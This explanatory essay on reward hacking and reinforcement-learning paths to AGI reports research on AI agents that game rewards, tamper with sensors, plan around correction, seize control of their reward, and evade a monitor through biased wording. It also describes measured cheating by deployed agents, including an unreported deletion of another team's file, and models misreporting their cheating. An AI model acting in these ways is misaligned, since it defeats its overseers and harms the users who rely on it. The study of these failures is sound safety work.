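An agent that keeps learning from its reward for years needs a reward that will not lead it astray. Reward hacking means gaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (2020), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced a collection of about 60 cases. In one, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, which stacking would raise. The agent instead turned the red block upside down, which raised that face and earned the reward without stacking.

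Anyone watching the arm could see the mistake, and the designers could then write a better reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call this patching in *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing reward hacking. Patching works only if somebody can tell that the behaviour is bad, which may become difficult. People could trust AlphaGo's strange move 37 because the reward in Go is exact. When the reward might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be either a discovery or a hack, and experts may be unable to tell which.

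### Byrnes's objection to the "Era of Experience"

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give RL agents good motives, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn mainly by RL. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for steering such agents would fail. Silver and Sutton proposed rewarding an agent with measured signals and letting users adjust the mix of signals by reporting how satisfied they are. Byrnes thinks neither the signals nor the reports would produce an agent that cares about the user.

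An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a fitness tracker could increase its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If it were rewarded for the user's hours of sleep, it could drug the user, and if it were rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results, it could bribe or threaten the examiner. A weak agent can do none of these things, but a more capable agent has more ways to increase its reward, and many of them don't help the user.

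The user's satisfaction is also a signal that the agent can influence. Good service raises it, but pressuring the user to give a good report might raise it too. Byrnes pictures the adjustable reward as two buttons, marked "good" and "bad", that set the weights on perhaps 100 measured signals. If every combination of weights would lead a very capable agent to do something dangerous, a clever way of choosing between them would not help.

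Byrnes supports his use of "every" mainly with examples and a challenge to anyone with a better reward function to write it down, so that he can show how an agent would exploit it. This doesn't prove that all reward functions fail. Byrnes himself thinks a good one probably exists, since human brains also learn from rewards and many people are kind, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it. His follow-up essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), adds that programmers write the reward functions of RL agents in code, not natural language, so they can't just enter "support human well-being". The code could call a language model to judge the agent's behaviour, but the agent could then earn reward by fooling that model.

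Byrnes also explains why he would not expect such an agent to develop concern for people. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but knowing this doesn't make them want to join the queue or want him to be served. People usually have such wishes because they are born with social drives. Chatbots behave as if they had them because pretraining makes a model reproduce the behaviour in human text. An agent that learned mainly from reward would have neither source. It would learn a great deal about people and cooperate with them as long as doing so increased its reward.

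This part of the argument applies less directly to the systems of 2026, which begin with pretraining. Byrnes accepts that a chatbot's apparent kindness is some evidence of how it will behave. But he expects the benefit of pretraining to fade as developers rely more on RL, and in 2025 he thought this had already begun. He does not establish how much RL a model can undergo before it loses what it learned from human text, which would have to be tested by experiment.

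### Correcting the reward in time

Silver and Sutton rely on people to correct the reward function at the first signs of trouble, and they never said that the first one would be right. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver described an agent whose overall goal is human well-being and that would change what it maximises as soon as people showed distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

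This is a serious reply because it requires only that people correct mistakes before they do lasting damage. Developers already train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this method works today and will keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal would then treat its programmers as an obstacle to plan around.

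The invented fitness assistant from the previous section shows where such a motive could come from. Its first formula scored a day with too little sleep 0.05 higher than a balanced one, until the user complained and the formula changed. Under the old formula, switching to balanced days lowers the agent's score by about 18 points over a year. An agent that looked only a day ahead would have no reason to prevent the complaint, but one that planned a year ahead by the old formula, and saw the complaint coming, would gain by preventing it.

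Silver and Sutton's footnote offers a way round this by allowing the user's feedback to be the agent's real reward. The agent would then have no reason to defend the old formula, but it would have an incentive to influence the feedback, which is the problem Byrnes raised about user approval.

Correction can also come too late because an agent with a value function chooses between plans by their estimated value, and the reward corrects a bad estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. That is soon enough if the plan was a late-night walk, but not if it was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

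The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Silver and Sutton's approach depends on people finding a good enough reward while agents are still easy to correct, but Byrnes expects agents to become hard to correct before that happens. He adds that early warnings may not help, because developers would train away the visible misbehaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

### Whether an advanced agent would take control of its reward

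Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a similar conclusion with a more formal argument in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Legg and Hutter had noted in 2007 that a perfect agent in control of its reward would give itself the maximum. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne asked whether an agent would seek that control.

The paper describes a hypothetical box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to work out what determines its reward. The designers want it to believe that its reward is the number on the box, but all its experience fits equally well with the reward being whatever number the camera sees.

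The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera explanation a 10% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the agent still receives 0.6 and has lost almost nothing. If it is right, the agent can gain 0.4 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain from trying is

0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40

Once the trick has worked, the agent's best plan is to keep the paper in place forever. People might remove it, so the agent gains by preventing this. More energy and equipment would always make the agent's position slightly more secure, and people need some of the same resources to live.

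The argument depends on six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, and runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation that its designers intended.
4. The experiment that separates the two explanations is cheap.
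5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including taking control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, such as people, if winning is possible.

The third assumption looks the most open to challenge. A person paid by bank transfer doesn't usually conclude that the point of the job is to change the number in the account, and a model pretrained on human text might share this bias. Whether the fifth and sixth assumptions hold depends on what the agent can reach. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also mention designs to which the argument might not apply, including agents that plan only a short way ahead.

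Farquhar and colleagues built a toy version of the problem in which an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, so the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to interfere with a sensor because this earns more reward, even when nobody suggests it. The result is weak evidence about the larger argument, because the agent could discover the trick by chance, practise it as often as needed, and had no people to outwit.

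### Turner's reply and the goals an agent learns

Alex Turner, who later joined Google DeepMind, rejects a step that comes before all six assumptions. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that an agent trained with reward need not want reward. The training algorithm uses reward as a signal to change the agent. When reward follows an action, the algorithm strengthens whatever inside the network led to that action, which may have nothing to do with reward.

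Suppose a robot receives reward whenever it puts litter in a bin. Early in training, it picks up a can and drops it in the bin more or less by accident. Training then strengthens its tendency to pick up cans and carry them to bins. After thousands of repetitions, the robot is drawn to litter. It may later become clever enough to learn that a computer in the next room issues the reward, and that it could tamper with the computer to set the reward to any value. But it would judge tampering by the motives it already has, and tampering puts no litter in any bin. The robot has also never tampered with the computer, so training has never strengthened any tendency to do so.

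People provide a partial analogy. As Byrnes points out, many people avoid an addictive drug because they foresee what it would do to them, although taking it would produce a large reward in the brain. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which changes their own rewards to fit their other goals. Byrnes does not find this reassuring, because an agent that overrules its reward function is out of control from its designer's point of view.

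Turner's argument works best for agents whose training strengthens habits directly. It is weaker for a planner such as MuZero, which searches for the actions that its world model predicts will earn the most total reward. If that model had learned to predict a reward of 1 for covering a camera, the search would favour covering the camera even if the agent had never done it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are concerned with this kind of agent. Designers will partly decide whether future systems resemble it.

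The reply also removes only one danger. If an agent doesn't pursue reward, it pursues something else that coincided with reward in training, and the designers may not know what. The DeepMind paper *Goal misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside an expert that always did so. The reward function was correct throughout, but the agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept losing reward.

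Google DeepMind's general paper on the subject, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), accepts that both kinds of failure can occur. Turner and the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg are among its co-authors. The paper names two sources of misalignment, which it defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' wishes. In specification gaming, the reward or training data encourages the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. The paper proposes to improve training by using AI to help people judge the system's work, and to monitor and restrict the system in case it has learned bad goals anyway. The laboratory therefore does not assume that a well-written reward is enough to make an agent safe.

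### MONA and the experiment with easy tests

MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, deals with hacks that need several steps. In ordinary RL, an action becomes more likely if it leads to high rewards later on, so an agent can learn to prepare a hack in one step and profit from it in another. Farquhar and colleagues remove this link by changing what each action earns credit for:

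ordinary RL: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be later, without waiting for the outcome. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but it has no incentive to learn steps that help only in ways the overseer did not foresee.

In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems by first writing ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then writing a program. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests only for correctness, not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much. An agent could therefore do well by writing correct but trivial tests and then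 a bad program that passed them.

The researchers trained Gemini on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and repeated the training ten times for each method. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary RL also credited the test-writing step for the program's later score, while MONA credited it only for the tests.

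Both agents wrote better programs at first. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and ten identical tests that used the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, so the program passed. The program's length penalty was also 0.016 smaller than a correct program's, because "return A" is eight characters shorter than "return sorted(A)". Later in training, the agent wrote programs that always gave the same answer. The MONA agent kept improving. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

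A second experiment shows that an agent trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. The agent summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that the applicant's finances pointed to the rewarded decision in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent trained with ordinary RL beat that limit with almost no penalties from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and to base its decision on the tone. The MONA agent stayed at about 0.4.

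These are small, artificial tasks with only two steps each, and the instruction to program badly may have affected what the agents tried. Still, a language model learned to get round its overseers through standard RL, without being told to. MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. The agent could also still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current action.

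### What MONA costs, and how it conflicts with long-term reward

An overseer can't approve of a good idea that looks like a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn. Such an agent can still do better than its teachers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from the next situation onwards, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. With perfect approval, the agent would do as well as possible, but real overseers are not perfect.

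A designer can compromise by letting the agent learn from real rewards a few steps ahead and using approval for everything after that. On the grid with the camera, looking further ahead tended to improve the agent's performance and also made it more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those.

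Silver and Sutton want agents that maximise success over months, with rewards based on consequences instead of advance human judgement. MONA relies on advance judgement, which must not depend on the actual consequences. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent again found a way to pass on the applicant's nationality.

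The language tutor in Silver and Sutton's essay would therefore behave differently under the two methods. Suppose a tedious exercise greatly improves a pupil's Spanish after six months, for reasons no teacher understands. An agent trained on exam results could discover this. A MONA agent would learn to set the exercise only if its overseer expected it to help. This restriction would also stop it from learning an unexpected way to get the exam questions in advance.

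Byrnes noticed that one group at Google DeepMind had described effective strategies that people don't understand as a goal, while another had described them as a danger. He thinks both are right. He is worried because he thinks MONA is too limiting and an agent probably needs long-term goals to reach AGI. The groups were at least in contact, since Silver and Sutton thank Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, for comments on their essay.

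Developers could use each method where it fits. A proof checker is hard to exploit, so training on its verdicts carries little risk and MONA would only limit the agent. MONA is most useful where people can't reliably judge either the results or the steps. An assistant that manages someone's health or business for a year may well be such a case, and Silver and Sutton also expect the most from long-term reward there.

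### Cheating by Gemini models in late 2026

Reward hacking is also a practical problem in released models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company runs each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

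The table gives the rates for three Google DeepMind models and three from other companies. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
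| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although the same company developed both. The low figures suggest that developers can train models not to cheat in situations like these. Byrnes would expect this, because his argument is about agents that can foresee and resist correction.

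The rates do not show that RL caused the cheating, because the models differ in pretraining, size, RL and safety training, and Gray Swan tested only the finished products. CyberScoop reports that researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no link between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Both findings are consistent with the idea that training with bad rewards produces models that cheat, but isolating the cause would require training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing them.

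Asking the models whether they cheated is also unreliable. AISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and called it wrong less than half the time. Some described what they had done as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A user who relied on an agent's account of its work would therefore miss some of the behaviour that most needed correcting.

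## Who holds this vision in 2026: Gemini, David Silver's company and Richard Sutton

The three Google DeepMind models that Gray Swan tested all belong to the Gemini family, Google's leading AI product. Gemini learns first from human data and then from reward. Richard Sutton and David Silver, the two people best known for defending a purer version of the reward-based view that leaves out human data, have both left DeepMind. Sutton left in 2023. Silver left in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through RL without human data.

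### How Gemini combines human data and reward

In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, Kahn (2026) describes how developers pretrain language models and then apply some RL in post-training, often by having people give the model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Google DeepMind trains Gemini in the same order. For the version that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, it added RL on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving.

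The order matters because RL needs some successes to work with. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times and training compares the attempts. Suppose it answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets two answers right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25, and each answer counts by its distance from that average:

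right answer: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong answer: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10^47 attempts, so it would almost never produce a right answer to learn from. Pretraining gives a model like Gemini its first successes, much as a well-matched opponent did for AlphaZero.

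Hassabis expects AGI to be built mainly on foundation models (large pretrained models that developers can adapt to many uses), perhaps with a few more breakthroughs. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he predicted AGI in 2030, give or take a year, and said the leading laboratories could see what was still missing and were working on it.

Hassabis called the success of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn language so easily from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He offered two explanations. Language may be more grounded in the physical world than linguists thought. The people who rate a model's answers also live in that world, so a little of their experience reaches the model through their ratings.

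Silver and Sutton use "grounded" more strictly, counting a rating as grounded only if the rater has tried out the answer. If text and ratings already carry a good deal of information about the world, it makes sense to keep improving Gemini and add more RL. But if only the consequences of actions can ground an agent's learning, the agent needs to spend much more of its training acting.

Hassabis had never relied on reward alone. He describes even the Atari agent as deep learning that found patterns in the screen, with RL on top to make decisions. AlphaFold, the laboratory's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over some 50 years, and it earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Gemini therefore departs much further from Silver's programme than from Hassabis's. Commercial pressure also contributed to this departure. Hassabis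 said that once language models worked, companies could improve them with engineering and money, and that the competition that followed may be the fiercest the technology industry has seen.

### Other ideas of AGI at Google DeepMind

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition of intelligence gave the reward-based view its theory, both have Google DeepMind affiliations on a long 2026 paper about what might follow AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider how AI could progress from human level to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes, which could run in parallel:

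1. Developers scale up the systems that reach AGI.
2. Researchers find a new paradigm to replace current methods.
3. Superintelligence emerges from large groups of agents working together.
4. AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems speed up the next round.

The theoretical endpoint is still "Universal AI", the subject of Hutter's work on AIXI. But RL has a smaller role in the paper than in "Reward is enough". Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers who run short of good human data may be able to train on data that agents generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This would extend the current approach rather than replace it.

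In 2021, Silver and his co-authors proposed that general intelligence could arise in a single agent maximising a single reward. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) move further from this hypothesis in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model, and that people will have to learn to organise and govern such societies.

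Google DeepMind therefore has no single view of how AGI will arrive. It still uses reward in nearly everything it builds, but only some of its researchers have believed that reward alone could produce AGI, and several of them have left.

### Silver's departure

Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees and has been a friend of Hassabis since their youth. The 2023 paper that introduced Gemini lists him as an author. Kahn reported on 30 January 2026 that Silver had left Google DeepMind after several months on sabbatical, and a company spokesperson confirmed his departure. The laboratory had told its staff earlier that month.

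Some accounts date Silver's departure to November 2025, apparently because the new company was created then. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026), the entrepreneur Geordie Rose, a friend of Silver's, set it up that month. Silver became a director on 16 January.

Silver gave his reason in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He wanted an elite laboratory devoted entirely to learning from experience, so that the approach would not be "just a corner of another place dedicated to LLMs" (large language models). As a founder, he has an interest in making his old employer sound conventional, but his account is direct testimony from DeepMind's former head of RL that his approach no longer set DeepMind's direction.

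### Who paid for Ineffable Intelligence

The company launched publicly in April 2026 with $1.1 billion in seed funding, the first substantial money a start-up raises. The deal valued it at $5.1 billion. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that this was Europe's largest seed round ever and that the venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led it. Silver has promised to give everything he makes from his shares to charity.

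Google is one of Ineffable Intelligence's investors, according to Quartz (2026), which cites the company, and an announcement by EQT Ventures, another investor. Google's cloud division also supplies computing power, according to Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, a press release of 16 June. Google therefore owns the laboratory that builds Gemini and has a stake in a company founded on the belief that models like Gemini will fall short. It may be backing a rival method as insurance, so the investment doesn't show that Google's managers share that belief.

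Nvidia, whose chips the company uses, contributed at least $250 million, according to a report that Quartz cites. Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's investment fund for AI companies, is providing money, help with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, as UKTN (2026) reports.

In September the company named six new recruits cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper, will run its RL research. Kahn takes this as a sign that the company will use AI to discover new learning methods, as DiscoRL did. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee the science team, had studied how several agents learn to cooperate and compete. Both had worked with Silver and another recruit, Chris Apps, on AlphaStar, the program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft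 II in 2019.

Constantin (2026) concludes in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that Silver is rebuilding a particular DeepMind team from the years before the lab reorganised around Gemini. That fits three of the six. The other three are Lasse Espeholt, who built weather models at Google, Alexandre Laterre, who led research at another AI company, and Heather Gorham, an investor who approached Silver about new forms of RL in 2024, long before he left DeepMind.

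### The plan for a superlearner

Silver wants to build what he calls a superlearner. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin at Sequoia describe it most fully in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They write that the system will have no pretraining and will not imitate anyone. It is supposed to discover everything through its own experience, from elementary motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, "in a world built to teach it". It might rediscover language and the laws of physics on the way.

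Building such a system requires a different computing setup from pretraining, which trains a model on a fixed dataset. An RL agent generates its data as it goes, and each round of acting, scoring and updating may have to wait for the previous one. NVIDIA says this puts more demand on memory and the connections between chips, and that engineers from both companies are working on this together. It also expects that experience so unlike human language may require new kinds of neural network.

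The plan tests the 2021 conjecture more directly than anything DeepMind built. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had the rules, a search method and an opponent that always matched its own skill. A superlearner would need an environment that rewards a beginner for learning to move and later rewards it for discovering physics. People will have to design that environment, and their choice of what to simulate may provide some of the guidance that Gemini gets from human text. Whether the result counts as learning without human knowledge depends on how much of that knowledge the designers build into the environment.

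The company's investors overstate the historical case. Huang and Lin say that removing human pretraining raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000, but AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and began with human games, and AlphaGo Zero's lead over it was much smaller. Huang and Lin also place AlphaProof in the same line of work, although it started from a great deal of human mathematics and code.

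Writing for EQT Ventures in *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues point to evolution, which produced minds capable of mathematics without any earlier intelligence to copy. This shows that intelligence can arise this way, but it took billions of years and an entire planet. Silver's company needs a much faster process, and it can't simply speed up evolution's environment, because nobody can simulate a planet in enough detail.

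There are no results yet to judge the plan by. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark score by the summer of 2026, and none had appeared by early December. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts, expects the first public result around February 2028, most likely in games or simulated environments. It notes that the company's main computing cluster began operating only in June and that new environments for RL take a year or two to develop. The lack of results after so short a time is weak evidence against the approach. But Huang and Lin are premature in writing that Silver "is proving" that agents can learn new ways to reason purely from an environment.

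### Whether language models can reach superintelligence

In WIRED, Silver calls human data a kind of fossil fuel. He says it provided "an amazing shortcut", but that only systems that learn for themselves can keep going without limit. His investor Index Ventures draws the same conclusion in *The Superlearner*, which says the company's thesis is that human knowledge is itself the ceiling on intelligence.

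Silver supports this with a thought experiment about a language model released in a society where everybody believes the earth is flat. If the model could not interact with the world, he says, it would go on believing this, even if it kept improving its own code. The improvements would help it learn what people had written, but they had written that the earth was flat.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because people who believed in a flat earth could still have recorded that ships disappear over the horizon hull first, or that travellers in the south see different stars. A model that was good at finding simple explanations might work out the truth from those observations. It would fail only if the observations were missing too, which is more likely for questions at the edge of science, where nobody has done the experiment.

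Developers can also let a pretrained model run experiments and then train it on the results. Silver's thought experiment supports giving AI systems experience, but not taking away what they learned from people. Most of his opponents accept that AI systems need experience.

For that, he needs the stronger claim that human ideas get in the way. Kahn reports that RL purists such as Silver think AI will have to discard human knowledge and work from first principles, because experts would have rated a move like AlphaGo's move 37 poorly. AlphaGo Zero gives this claim modest support, since it did slightly better than the version that began with human games. AlphaProof is evidence against it, because a beginner at mathematics, unlike a beginner at Go, has almost no successes to learn from. Most sciences resemble mathematics in this respect, so a superlearner will need a long series of easier tasks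 in place of pretraining.

Silver told NVIDIA that researchers have largely solved the easier problem of AI, which is to build systems that know what people already know. The harder problem is to build systems that discover new knowledge. By the end of 2026, systems that began with human text had also discovered some new knowledge, in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and in Google DeepMind's own work in number theory. RL contributed to those systems, so they are evidence against the need to start without human data, but not against the use of reward.

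Genewein and colleagues supply a further reason to expect more from the current route. They estimate that each year better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, that developers spend 2.5 times as much on it, and that improved algorithms make it go three times as far:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to a factor of 10 a year, or 1,000 in three years. More computing power does not guarantee new abilities, and they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade. A superlearner would also benefit from cheaper computing, but pretrained models already work, so their developers know what they are scaling up.

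Silver's argument therefore looks strongest as a prediction about the long run. Agents may some day have little left to learn from human text, and they will then have to find things out for themselves. But he may be wrong that they should start without human text.

### Sutton's place in the story

Press accounts disagree about where Sutton works, which affects how much of the vision one can credit to Google DeepMind. He has been a professor at the University of Alberta since 2003. From 2017 to 2023 he also worked for DeepMind, which had opened an office in Edmonton with him as one of its leaders. He co-wrote "Reward is enough" in 2021, while he was there. DeepMind closed the office in early 2023, and in September Sutton joined Keen Technologies, an AGI company founded by the video game programmer John Carmack.

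The biography that the Association for Computing Machinery published with Sutton's Turing Award in March 2025 lists the university, Keen and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, with DeepMind as a former employer. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" came out a month later, so David Silver wrote it as a Google DeepMind researcher, though he has since left, and Sutton wrote it as a former colleague. Accounts that describe both as DeepMind researchers at the time are wrong about Sutton.

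Sutton is at least as sceptical of language models as Silver. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they have no real goal. Patel suggested that pretraining could give an agent a good start before it learns from experience. Sutton rejected this, arguing that without a goal no answer is right or wrong, so there is no basis for calling what the model has learned knowledge. The eight attempts at a mathematics problem suggest a reply to him. Pretrained models get better at earning a reward once developers add one, and they improve faster than a network that starts from nothing.

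### Succession and human benefit

Sutton also holds a view about the future that neither Google DeepMind nor his co-authors have adopted. In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded for a conference in Shanghai in 2023, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. He gave Patel the argument in four steps:

1. Humanity has no single government or agreed view that could decide how the world should be run.
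2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced people is inevitable. The fourth step is the most doubtful. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the most intelligent people seldom run countries or companies, and whoever runs them depends on laws, property and the cooperation of others. A superintelligent system might overcome these limits, but that depends partly on its goals and on what its makers allow it to control. The first step is also weaker than it sounds, because governments can restrict a technology without agreeing on much else.

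Succession could be a disaster even if it were certain, but Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He sees the arrival of designed intelligence as a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that reproduce to things that somebody understands and builds. He told Patel that people may choose to see such systems as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He prefers the first. But parents usually hope their children will outlive them, not push them aside, and pride in these systems would be little comfort to anyone they harmed.

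In the Stanford conversation, Hassabis said he hoped AI would help cure diseases and produce abundant energy, and that it would be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit. He wants economists to work out how everybody could share in the gains, and philosophers to consider what would give people's lives meaning and purpose. He said much depends on what people do in the next few years, and told the students not to listen to anyone who says the future is already written.

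Silver's public statements are closer to Hassabis's than to Sutton's. He told WIRED that somebody has to build superintelligence "for the benefit of humanity". The 2025 essay he co-wrote with Sutton proposed rewards that users could correct, and it does not argue for succession. One can therefore believe that agents should learn mainly from reward and still want people to remain in charge of them. However, the makers of a system that learned nothing from people would have less reason to assume that it shared their aims.

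## The claim that general AI will be a tool

Hassabis wants people to stay in charge of AI and has repeatedly called it a tool. He has used the word in more than one way, and whether it is consistent with his laboratory's long effort to build agents depends on the meaning.

### What Hassabis has said

In an interview with Perrigo (2025) for TIME magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis described AI as a tool for investigating chemistry, physics and biology. He also expected it to become "more autonomous, more agent-based" over the next few years. He said it would be extremely difficult to stay in charge of such systems, because people would need guardrails that a highly capable, self-improving system could not move.

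In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in the journal *Daedalus*, James Manyika asked his Google colleague Hassabis whether scientists should think of AI as a tool, a collaborator or something else. Hassabis answered that it would be a tool "for the next decade or so", for work such as calculation, pattern matching and low-level coding. Human experts would supply the conjectures, and AI might make those experts 10 or 100 times more efficient. After that decade, he said, AI systems may become more like collaborators.

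In May 2026 he called the coming year of AI agents "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. Society would find out how well it copes with agents before much more powerful systems arrive.

When Hassabis spoke at Stanford in the same month, the last student to ask a question wanted to know what AI should not touch. According to the transcript that McDowell published in June, Hassabis recommended building the first systems as "intelligent tools", which he said would already be AGI. Researchers could use them to define consciousness more rigorously, and society could then decide whether to cross a "second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious. Hassabis thinks a system can be intelligent without being conscious, so developers have a choice. He was giving advice about what to build first and did not say that AGI is bound to be a tool.

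His dates are hard to reconcile. A decade from early 2026 ends in 2036, but he told Axios that he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He also says that AGI must be able to form valuable conjectures of its own. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. An AGI that passed this test in 2030 could do the part of science he reserves for human experts about six years before his decade ends. People could still choose which conjectures to pursue, but they would no longer be the only ones forming them.

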